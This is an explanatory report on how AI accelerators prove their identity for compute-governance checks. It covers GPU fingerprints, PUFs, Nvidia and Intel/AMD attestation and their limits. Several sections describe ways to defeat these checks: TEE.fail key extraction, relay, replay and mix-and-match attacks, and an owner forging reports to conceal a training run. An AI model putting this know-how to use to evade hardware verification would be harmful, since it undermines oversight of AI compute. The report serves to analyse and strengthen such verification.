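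*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares two L40 chips. Their average latencies differed by only 0.28 cycles, but their latency maps correlated at just 0.63, and a classifier told the two chips apart every time.

Load was a bigger problem. Alpay and Başaran trained another classifier to recognise which of a chip's 142 SMs it was running on. When trained on an idle chip and tested on a busy one, it was 8.5% accurate. Training it under load raised that to 91.4%. The test compared locations within one chip rather than different chips, but it suggests that a reference taken from an idle chip in a factory may not match the same chip at work in a data centre.

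Results from two L40s are also weak evidence about thousands. The second ran on a different driver, and part of its fingerprint may reflect which SMs were disabled. The L40's silicon has 144 SMs, two of them disabled, and Alpay and Başaran think this probably contributes to the pattern. Only 10,296 different pairs are possible, so in a large fleet many chips would share the same pair and would have to be told apart by manufacturing variation.

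The best evidence on a chip used for large-scale AI comes from *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). The paper proposes an alternative to stored keys, which an attacker with physical access might extract. The chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) race to increase a shared counter, and the values they read show the order in which they reached it. A number called a seed determines which thread (one strand of the program) takes part on each SM and how long it waits. Changing the seed changes the fingerprint, so a verifier can use a new seed each time to prevent an attacker from reusing an old recording.

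Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test on each GPU ten times per seed, using two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of each ten runs as enrolment and the other two as verification. The enrolled fingerprint closest to a verification run's fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match of two verification runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test of 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct.

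These are good results for a small trial, but they don't measure the false-acceptance rate, which is how often a verifier would accept a chip that nobody had enrolled. The procedure always picks the closest of the 24 enrolled GPUs. Rejecting other chips would require a threshold for how close a match must be, and some runs on the same GPU differed a lot. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more GPUs, temperature changes, transport, restarts and use over a chip's lifetime.

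Enrolment would also take about seven hours per chip. Using a fresh seed every day for three years requires about 1,100 seeds, and each seed takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

Other researchers use the word "fingerprint" for signs that identify only a type of chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small numerical deviations that identify a GPU's model but are the same for every GPU of that model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports on a method that infers the family of chips used in training from a model's published weights. Neither method could check whether a particular chip is on a list of 64 serial numbers.

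### Enrolling the wrong object

Verification shows only that an object matches the one somebody enrolled. If a smuggler enrols a dummy server as genuine, the dummy will pass every later check and the real server will fail them.

Arenas, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Artifact Authenticity with Unclonable Optical Tags*, consider this risk for goods coated with microscopic reflectors, whose pattern a camera can record through a microscope. A dishonest vendor might register counterfeits, or pose as a competitor and register poor-quality goods in its name. To prevent this, the protocols let only authenticated vendors register goods, make each registration hard to deny later, and have a trusted device carry out the cryptographic steps. The researchers checked the protocols with ProVerif, a tool for analysing cryptographic protocols. The proof assumes that nobody can clone the coating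 or detach it without leaving evidence.

Signed enrolments help identify a vendor who lied, but they do not prevent the lie. For AI chips, the maker could enrol each chip during factory testing, before any buyer controls it, and an independent party could re-measure a random sample. Tee and Happel also propose registration before sale. Chips already in use are harder to deal with, because the owner would choose which chips to present.

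### Imitating the answers

A forger can imitate a chip without rebuilding its silicon if a computer can give the same answers. With a configured secret, this is easy for a maker that kept a copy of the key or installed the same key in several devices. The maker can avoid this by letting each chip generate its own key internally and allowing outsiders to audit the process. A public list of device keys would also expose any key that appeared twice, but not a copy the maker had kept.

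A fingerprint database has a similar weakness, because it contains the answers to future challenges. The verifier can keep the database secret and use each challenge-response pair only once. Or it can store only the helper data and a digest of the derived secret, as in the protocol by Arenas and colleagues, which compares digests.

Statistical modelling threatens strong PUFs, which accept a very large number of challenges. An attacker collects some challenge-response pairs and trains a model to predict the other responses. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting both the model's accuracy and how many pairs the attacker needs to reach it. The same attack may succeed against two designs but need far more pairs for one than for the other.

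The model does not have to be very accurate to pass. In the worked example, a model that predicts 75% of the bits makes 64 errors on average, so the verifier would accept its answers slightly more than half the time. At 80% accuracy it would pass about 98% of the time. A threshold much looser than the noise requires mainly helps forgers. Lowering it from 64 bits to 32 would cut the 80% model's pass rate to about 0.1%, while still rejecting the genuine chip less than once in a million readings.

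*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) reports a design that was harder to model. Several standard models learned their training data perfectly but predicted new response bits correctly only 50% to 51% of the time, about as well as guessing, and never got a whole 32-bit response right. However, the designers were testing their own circuit, and a better model might still succeed. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* notes that neural networks later learned several PUF variants that had seemed harder to model.

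The usual defences are to limit how many challenge-response pairs an attacker can collect, or to use the PUF only to make an internal key, so that no response leaves the chip. Neither works for the GPU fingerprints, because the owner can run the measuring program as often as they like. Tee and Happel rely on response time instead, since a simulation may be too slow to meet the deadline. They also suggest keeping different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an attacker who has beaten the known ones might still fail on a new one. They have not yet tested whether an attacker could simulate an H200 fast enough.

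### Ageing, heat and voltage

Chips change as they age. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) tracked SRAM on 16 Arduino circuit boards for two years and collected about 175 million measurements. The number of bits that differed from the original reference rose by 19.3%, less than earlier accelerated-ageing tests had suggested. If the chip in the worked example aged at the same rate, its average error would rise from about 13 bits to about 15, still far below the threshold. But an Arduino under normal conditions is under less stress than a chip that runs under heavy load in a data centre for years.

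Temperature and supply voltage can flip bits too. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) recommends choosing stable bits at enrolment and, if necessary, using a longer fingerprint. A verifier could also update the reference after each successful check to follow the chip's slow drift. Each update is another opportunity for false enrolment, so it should need the same safeguards as the original enrolment.

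Ageing can also be useful evidence. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) proposes using the drift in SRAM responses to spot used chips sold as new.

### An anchor on the wrong part

An uncopyable hologram on a shipping box authenticates only the box, not its contents. A seal on a server's chassis, like a chassis serial number, can stay in place after the GPUs are removed. Electronic anchors have the same limitation. If the PUF is in a separate security chip on the circuit board, its responses identify that chip, not the eight GPUs beside it.

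For a claim about accelerators, the anchor therefore has to be inside each accelerator, preferably in the parts that do the computing. The GPU timing fingerprints have this advantage because they measure the same SMs that carry out the training. If an anchor has to go on the outside, its seal should break visibly when someone removes it, and an inspector still has to examine the seal.

### What happened to IBM's forecast

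At the 2018 conference, IBM expected the first crypto anchors to reach businesses within 18 months. Kind predicted that within five years they would halve the number of counterfeit goods related to health and safety. TechTarget reports his estimate that all counterfeit goods were worth $1.8 trillion but gives no starting figure for health and safety goods, so the forecast is hard to check. No published count appears to show whether it came true.

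IBM built a platform that connects anchors from many vendors and integrated it with Blockchain Transparent Supply, the system behind its IBM Food Trust network. IBM Research's account includes no figures for how many companies or products use the platform.

The configured secret is the crypto anchor used at large scale in AI hardware. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each of its data-centre GPUs during production, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report from December 2026.

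## How does an AI chip prove which chip it is?

An Nvidia data-centre GPU responds to a challenge using a key unique to that chip, and Nvidia's certificates can be used to verify the key. Nvidia publishes only an outline of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, by intercepting certificates and reports between the chip and the software that checks them. They inferred much of what happens inside the chip from patents and talks. Suppose the accelerator with serial number 17 on team T's list is an H100.

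### From the factory to start-up

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into each chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this device identity key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. Nvidia also issues a device identity certificate for the matching public key.

The key is a configured secret rather than a physical fingerprint or PUF, so its uniqueness depends on the factory.

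When accelerator 17 starts, a procedure called secure boot checks that each piece of firmware has a valid Nvidia signature before the chip runs it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. But an old Nvidia version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so a verifier needs to know which version is running.

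The chip therefore measures its firmware and mixes certain measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The device identity key signs a certificate for the new public key, and the new private key signs the reports. The attestation key changes if the firmware in the formula changes, so an ordinary update may replace it. An inspector who wants to recognise accelerator 17 next year should therefore record its device identity certificate.

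It is unclear which part of the chip performs attestation. Nvidia assigned the job to one security processor in a talk and to another in its patents. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts Nvidia, but an outside auditor who wanted to examine the code that handles the key would need to know which processor runs it.

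### Five certificates

The verifier, here a program, starts with a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver, the software the host machine uses to control the GPU.

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | GPU |
| Device identity | One genuine Nvidia GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual devices | Driver |
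| Model | Nvidia's authority for this model of GPU | Driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root key | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row matters because a malicious driver could supply a false root certificate and a complete false chain beneath it, with every signature valid. The verifier guards against this by starting from a copy of Nvidia's root certificate that it already holds.

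The verifier also checks with an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If someone extracts one GPU's key, Nvidia can revoke that GPU's certificate without affecting other GPUs. Nvidia, or a government with power over it, could also use this service to make an uncompromised chip fail attestation.

### The report and the verdict

Once the chain checks out, the attestation proceeds as follows:

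1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce.
2. **Report.** The GPU returns a signed report. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI workloads in the cloud, describes how the GPU includes the nonce and signs with its attestation key. The report also has 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, firmware that the GPU needs to start.
3. **Signature.** The verifier checks the signature against the attestation certificate and makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent.
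4. **Reference values.** It downloads the expected measurements for those versions from Nvidia. These files have their own signatures and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
5. **Comparison.** It compares each measurement with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier downloads the reference values for the versions named in the attestation report. A GPU with outdated firmware could therefore still match them, so a careful verifier also sets a minimum version.

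The user can mark the GPU as ready for work after it passes the check, but the mark alone is poor evidence that it passed. In its August release notes, Nvidia (2025) warns that a GPU started in debugging mode already carries the mark. Such a GPU fails attestation because the report shows the mode. Users can also set the mark without attesting the GPU.

Nvidia makes the chip, certifies the key, answers the revocation queries and publishes the reference values. It also offers a remote verification service. A buyer who runs the verifier independently doesn't need that service but still depends on Nvidia for the rest.

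### From the key to the serial number

The procedure establishes that a key belongs to a genuine H100. Team T's list contains the number 17, which is printed on a label, but the report as Gu and colleagues describe it has no field for that number. Each certificate has a "serial number", but under the usual Internet format it identifies the certificate, not the product.

Someone therefore needs a table that matches each GPU's public key to its printed number. Nvidia is the natural choice to keep it, because it installs the keys and knows which product each one went into. The company that builds the server would have to add which GPUs went into which chassis.

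Suppose a clerical error swaps the keys listed in the table for accelerators 17 and 18. An inspector at site F would find that both chips are genuine but that each signs with the key listed for the other, and she may accuse an honest owner of switching the labels. An insider could do more harm by listing the key of a chip at site G for accelerator 17. The chip at G would then pass as accelerator 17, and every signature would still be valid, because the chips don't sign the table that matches keys to accelerators.

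If the table matching keys to serial numbers is private, an outsider has to ask its keeper which serial number belongs to a key and trust the answer. The keeper also learns which chips the outsider is investigating. A rival government would dislike both. Publishing the whole table would solve both problems, but it could help competitors count sales or track particular chips.

A compromise would be for Nvidia to publish a digest of each row as it makes the chips:

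row digest = H(serial number, public key, random value)

Nvidia could later show the contents of row 17 to an inspector, who could check that nobody had changed them since publication. Serial numbers are easy to guess, so without the random value, anyone who had seen a chip's public key could try serial numbers until a digest matched. The digest would not correct a row that was wrong from the beginning.

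An inspector could also build a table on her first visit by recording each chip's label and the key it uses to respond. On later visits, she could check whether the same chips were still there using the table instead of the labels. The table would not show whether the labels were correct on the first visit.

### How other devices identify themselves

Many servers also contain a TPM, the separate security chip that Sokolov emulated in software. Its permanent identity is an endorsement key, which the maker usually certifies. The TPM normally uses this key to decrypt and creates a separate attestation key for signing, partly so that different services cannot track one machine by its signatures.

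A certification authority can check that the endorsement key and the attestation key are in the same TPM. It encrypts a secret that the TPM can recover only if it holds both keys. If the TPM returns the secret, the authority certifies the attestation key.

Like any anchor on a separate chip, this identifies the TPM and not the GPUs. If the TPM is on a removable module, its identity moves with the module.

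The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry's Trusted Computing Group (TCG), gives an identity to devices that have no separate security chip. The device starts with a unique secret *S*₀. Each layer of software receives a secret that depends on the previous secret and on its own code:

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₙ, H(code of layer *n*+1))

*F* is a one-way function, so a later layer cannot use its own secret to recover an earlier one. Altering one layer changes the secrets, and therefore the keys, of that layer and every layer after it. Nvidia's attestation key uses the same idea, with a fused secret and measured firmware.

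IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for identifying devices on a network, comes closer to solving the serial-number problem. The manufacturer installs a key and a certificate, together called the initial device identifier, and the certificate normally includes the product's serial number. The manufacturer's signature on the certificate links the key to that number, so nobody has to look up the link in a database. The certificate could still contain a false number, or the device could carry another device's label.

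The standard also lets the buyer add a local identifier with its own certificate. Team T could use one to show that accelerator 17 is enrolled in T's network, but not that T legally owns it, since a company can enrol equipment it rents.

A TCG platform certificate is a hardware bill of materials for the whole server, signed by the builder. It lists the server's components, optionally with serial numbers. A reference to the TPM's endorsement certificate ties the list to that TPM. After a repair, an authorised party can sign an additional certificate that records the change.

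Suppose T replaces one of the server's GPUs. Software that compares the server with its platform certificate will detect the swap if the new GPU reports a different serial number. But a serial number is only data, so the new GPU might be made to report the old one. The swap would be harder to hide if the platform certificate also included each GPU's device certificate, because the verifier could then challenge the GPU to prove that it holds the matching private key.

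### Why the host processor has to sign as well

A program on the server's main processor (CPU) controls the GPU's work. It loads the data, starts the training and saves the result. The measurements in the GPU's report cover only the GPU's firmware and configuration, so the report would look the same if T had tampered with that program.

The missing evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Both can protect a virtual machine, a complete software computer running inside a physical one. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and its memory is encrypted so that the server's administrators cannot read it. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode works only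 when the CPU runs a confidential virtual machine.

On an Intel server, the virtual machine obtains a local report of its measurements and sends it to a protected program called the Quoting Enclave, as *EnclaveX* describes. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which is itself signed by a key that Intel has certified. The signed report is called a quote. Verifying the whole server therefore depends on Nvidia's keys as well as those of Intel or AMD.

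There are two main ways to combine the CPU's and GPU's evidence. One is to run the program that verifies the GPU inside the confidential virtual machine, as in the setup Gu and colleagues studied. If the CPU's measurements cover that program, a remote buyer can check them to learn which program examined the GPU. The other is to send both reports to an outside verifier. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters of servers, puts the GPU's evidence into one combined report for each server and uses the CPU as the trust anchor. Nvidia's remote service likewise checks the CPU and GPU evidence together, before the workload receives secrets such as the key that decrypts a model.

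Two valid reports could still come from two different servers, a risk related to the relay attack. Inside a server, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU communicate over an encrypted session. They establish a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in total on an H100. The joint evidence is convincing only if the GPU that signed the report is also the GPU at the other end of this session.

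Gu and colleagues stress that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Researchers have found many flaws in both AMD's and Intel's protections, so the CPU's firmware needs the same version checks as the GPU's.

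### Eight GPUs in one system

Hopper's confidential mode originally allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, and most large models don't fit on one GPU. Nvidia then added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. According to Nvidia's announcement, attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches.

Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between the GPUs themselves. GPU-to-GPU traffic uses NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and encrypting it on Hopper would have slowed it too much. Anyone able to tap the links or switches might read or alter this traffic. The GPUs would still produce valid reports, because the attack would not affect their keys or firmware.

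*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that Hopper's main memory is not encrypted either. The memory is inside the same package as the processor, and Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. Such an attack is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which may deter a thief in a cloud data centre but is less likely to deter a state that owns thousands of chips and can sacrifice some.

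Gu and colleagues also found smaller gaps in the H100. The CPU and GPU encrypted the contents of their commands but left much of the accompanying information readable. A hostile host could change some of it and reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers also tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from outside the protected area. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 returned non-zero values, and no public documentation explains what all of those registers do. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

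Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic, but the software took longer. The August 2025 release notes still limited confidential mode to one B200, a Blackwell GPU, per virtual machine. A user in the developer-forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported working systems with eight. Nvidia now lists up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted NVLink.

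It is less clear whether the large Blackwell AI chips also encrypt their main memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 does, although they could not test one. The release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a different Blackwell card whose memory is outside the processor package. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but they don't include memory in their list of the encrypted paths that slow the system down. A buyer who needs this protection should ask for a specification of the exact product.

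If T's 64 accelerators are in eight such servers, a complete check involves 64 GPU reports and at least eight CPU reports. Together, the reports describe eight attested systems, but they do not show that these systems worked on the same training run, because NVLink encryption covers only traffic within each server.

Traffic between servers was also a problem in 2025 because Nvidia's confidential modes did not let network cards read GPU memory directly, as they usually do. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second when confidential GPUs communicated through the CPU, compared with 40 without the protection.

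### What confidential computing costs

Recent measurements put the cost of confidential mode at a few per cent for well-configured systems that serve models to users. Training costs more.

| Test | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One H100 serving a model (Chrapek and colleagues) | 4–8% |
| One B200, adapted software (Asad and Grunseid) | usually under 1% |
| One B200, unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | 34–39% |
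| Four B200s serving a large model (Asad and Grunseid) | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s serving a large model (Asad and Grunseid) | about 3% |
| Eight B200s training a model (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% |
| B300s serving a large model (Nvidia) | 1–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid ran each test with and without protection on the same server. The calculations inside the GPU took almost no extra time. The delays came from communication, starting with the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each submission took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test the software made about 185 submissions for every step of text generation:

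185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, close to the prediction. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole sequence of instructions and submitting it at once. The 34–39% losses occurred instead because the CPU had to wait for each step's encrypted result before it could prepare the next step. A software change removed most of that wait too.

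The slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic is harder to remove, because it grows with the share of time that GPUs spend exchanging data. GPUs exchange data constantly during training, which explains the 10–13% loss of speed. To train at its previous speed, T would need roughly seven to ten accelerators on top of its 64, before counting any delay between servers.

Nvidia advertises 98% of unprotected performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of user load and text length in its B300 table reach that figure. The average loss across all 14 is 3.9%. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so independent tests on Blackwell would be welcome. The academic results for the H100 are at least in a similar range.

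Most of this overhead comes from keeping data secret rather than from identifying the chip. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes.

### What a valid report proves

If accelerator 17 passes, its report was signed with a key certified by a second key, which Nvidia had certified as belonging to a genuine H100. The pass also shows that the measured firmware and settings matched values Nvidia had published. The nonce shows that the signing took place after the challenge. All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the keys.

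The report does not show who owns the chip or where it is. If T sells accelerator 17, the fused key stays in the chip, and the new owner can produce equally valid reports. Alpay and Alpay developed their timing measurements partly because the report leaves out location.

The report also covers little of a chip's physical condition. The measurements are hashes of selected firmware and settings, so they would not reveal a tap on an unencrypted link, a replaced cooling system or years of wear.

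Finally, none of the 64 records is a digest of an AI model. Accelerator 17 could return the same measurements while training the model with digest *h*, running a weather simulation or sitting idle. To provide evidence about the model, measured software on the CPU side has to hash the model file and include the digest in what the server signs.

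## When can a valid attestation come from the wrong machine?

Suppose an inspector challenges one of the eight servers at facility F and receives a report that passes every check. She knows that a certified key signed it, but she still has to infer that the key is inside the server she challenged, that this server does the work, and that its condition matches the report. Four kinds of failure can make those inferences wrong.

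| Failure | False assumption | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Only the genuine machine can sign with its key | Keep attackers away from the hardware, and revoke the key once someone discovers the theft |
| Relay | The machine that answers is the machine under examination | Tie the answer to an encrypted session, a chassis or a site |
| Replay | A valid report describes the present | Require a fresh nonce in every report |
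| Later alteration | A machine that passed is still in the same state | Repeat the check, and lock keys to the approved state |

A nonce exposes a replay, but an attacker can still relay the fresh number to a genuine server elsewhere. As a defence, measured software on the genuine server can create a session key and include its digest in the signed report. The inspector encrypts what she sends with that key, so a relay can forward the traffic but cannot read it. She then knows her data reaches a genuine server, but that server could be in another country. To locate it, she needs evidence about the chassis or the site, or a measurement of signal delay.

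*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes a harder case, the "mix-and-match" attack. The attacker runs the workload on one machine and combines its evidence with evidence from another machine in a trusted data centre. Each piece of evidence is valid, but the combination describes a server that does not exist.

Later alteration is partly a matter of timing. Suppose T runs unapproved firmware for six hours and then restores the approved version. If the inspector's challenges arrive at random, once every 24 hours on average, the chance that at least one falls within those six hours is:

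1 − e^(−6/24) ≈ 22%

With an average of one challenge per hour, the chance rises to about 99.8%. Challenges at fixed times are much weaker, because T can make the change between two of them. The inspector also has to treat unexplained silence as suspicious, or T could take the server offline for six hours.

Repeated checks catch only changes that the measurements cover. If the server measures its software only at start-up, altering a program in memory afterwards does not change the measurements.

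### The TEE.fail attack

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack that recovers attestation keys from current servers. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. Earlier work had put a comparable setup at around $170,000.

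The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15.

The researchers recovered keys from Intel servers that had every available update and Intel's highest trust status. With such a key, they could sign reports for protected virtual machines that did not exist. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest trust level. On AMD servers, the researchers recovered signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that TEE.fail works against DDR5 memory,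 while WireTap and Battering RAM, two related attacks made public a few weeks earlier, worked only against the older DDR4.

In the result that matters most for AI, Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. Nvidia's attestation check then passed while they ran GPU workloads, including a language-model application, outside the protected environment.

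The attack combined a stolen CPU key with a genuine report borrowed from a GPU. It did not require a stolen GPU key, and none was reported. The false evidence concerned the CPU side, which is supposed to show that trustworthy software checked the GPU and is connected to it.

If team T could forge the CPU reports, 64 valid GPU reports, each with a different device identity, would still be evidence of 64 genuine GPUs. But the inspector could no longer conclude that those GPUs were in the servers at F or had done the work.

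Protecting attestation keys better would not be enough to solve the problem. The researchers also recovered a private key directly from a protected program on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data confidential. With that key, they obtained the network's master key without having to forge a report. If T's servers held a customer's confidential model, an attacker might likewise try to extract the key that decrypts it.

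### What the chip makers promise

A threat model lists the attackers a product is meant to resist. Intel acknowledges in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its 4th and 5th Gen Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but still treats such physical attacks as outside its threat model. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

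When a maker calls an attack "out of scope", it makes no promises about that attack, but it may still fix the flaw. AMD also declined to fix the flaw described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which attackers can exploit only with access to the motherboard. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, which AMD fixed as an extra precaution.

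Marketing claims can be broader than the threat model described earlier. Wombatech (2025), an article that compares vendors' public statements, quotes Nvidia as claiming protection even against "anyone with physical access to the servers". The threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU's package, so a buyer should rely on it rather than on the marketing.

The exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators. Guards and locked rooms keep most of these people away from the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues also argue that a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

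Neither argument works when the owner is the suspect. T employs the guards at F, can open the servers there whenever it likes and controls their operating systems, so it already has both kinds of access that TEE.fail requires. T may also have more to gain than a cloud provider, since a successful lie could conceal a whole training run.

Some blockchain networks had the same problem because they admitted any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it was and whoever owned it. The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and recommended that such networks require permission in addition to a valid attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them. A regulator could likewise accept reports only from machines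 it has already registered.

### One stolen key, many false machines

A thief can copy a private key to any number of computers. The key that TEE.fail recovers from an Intel server is especially valuable because Intel's system uses it to certify attestation keys, so whoever holds it can certify new attestation keys.

The forged reports all carry the identity of the server whose key was stolen. If T used one stolen key to fake eight servers, an inspector who compared their identities would see that they were the same, but eight customers who each checked only their own server would notice nothing wrong. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public registry of attestation keys that would make duplicates visible. A duplicate would not always mean theft, since a host can also copy a key by accident when it clones a virtual machine.

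T could avoid duplicates by taking a key from each of its eight servers. At 15 minutes per server, that would take two hours, and T could reuse the equipment. Checking for duplicates therefore works against a thief who has reached one machine, but not against someone who owns many.

To revoke a stolen key, the manufacturer adds the key's certificate to a signed list. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes a service from which verifiers can download such lists. A verifier then rejects any report that depends on a listed certificate. But someone first has to discover the theft. An owner who has copied a key from his own server has no reason to report it, and the server can keep producing genuine reports.

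When a software flaw affects a whole product line, the maker instead issues an update and verifiers stop accepting older versions. Intel calls this process TCB recovery (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the components that security depends on). It can work even for serious flaws, such as one reported by Tom's Hardware that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports by changing firmware. It does not work for TEE.fail because, as Intel has indicated, an update cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory.

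Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 affected servers and someone has stolen the key of one. If verifiers know which one, revocation excludes only that server. If they don't, they can either keep accepting all 10,000 or reject the whole product line, including 9,999 uncompromised servers. The owners of the uncompromised servers would have no update to install, so they would need new processors or some other evidence that their machines are safe.

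Revocation also casts doubt on old records. If T trained its model in spring and the manufacturer revokes the signing key in autumn, a buyer cannot tell from the signature alone whether a report dated spring is genuine or was forged later. An independent party that recorded the report's digest in spring could show that the report existed then. That would help only if the key was stolen after the digest was recorded, and the date of the theft may be unknown.

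### Tying a report to a known data centre

If the hardware cannot resist its owner, a verifier can look for evidence that someone more trustworthy has custody of it. Rezabek and colleagues propose a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the chip maker's evidence with the cloud provider's. The provider certifies the TPM in each server. On a bare-metal server, which a single customer rents whole, the protocol has four steps:

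1. At start-up, the server stores measurements of its firmware, operating system and virtualisation software in the TPM.
2. A software version of the TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those measurements match the approved values. The physical TPM signs a digest of this key.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes the key's digest in its own report, which it obtains through the CPU maker's attestation system.
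4. The verifier checks the nonces, the signatures and certificates, the key's digest, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

If T changed the software underneath the virtual machine, the measurements would change and the attestation key would stop working. Two servers with the same software produce the same measurements, so a server's identity comes from the provider's certificate for the TPM and a hardware number in the CPU's report. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) also lists time limits on replies among DCEA's defences, since a long relay takes longer to answer.

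Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and timed each operation 500 times. A complete check took roughly 0.6 seconds for a confidential virtual machine. Their slower bare-metal figures add up to just under two seconds, so hourly checks would be practical. These experiments measured speed, while the claim that DCEA prevents relays rests on a formal proof, which assumes that the attacker controls only software and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Of the five cloud providers they compared, only Google offered everything needed for both the bare-metal and the ordinary cloud version.

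DCEA also assumes the provider is honest about its building and certificates. If T owns F and issues the certificates, T is vouching for itself. The protocol would be more useful if an independent company ran the building, kept T's staff away from the open servers and certified the TPMs.

Google now offers its customers a simpler check, using a public registry of its host machines described in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. A verifier takes the hardware number from an Intel certificate and looks it up to find the machine's region and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. A second check ties the report to one virtual machine, so a customer can't substitute a report from another. In a survey written before this service was available, the Ritual engineer criticised Google for offering no signed statement of custody for such machines.

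Flashbots, a blockchain company that employs several of DCEA's designers, has added Google's check to its verification software but would prefer a system that any hosting company could adopt. If someone used an attack like TEE.fail to steal a key from a server in Google's registry, forged reports would carry that server's registered identity. The registry can narrow the suspects to people with access to Google's buildings, but it still depends on Google to keep attackers out.

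Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, and it is meant to work for any operator of Intel servers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format. Owners, cloud providers or fleet managers sign the statements, not Intel, so a verifier has to check who signed as well as who the named owner is. If T signs a statement about its own servers, a regulator learns only that T claims to own them.

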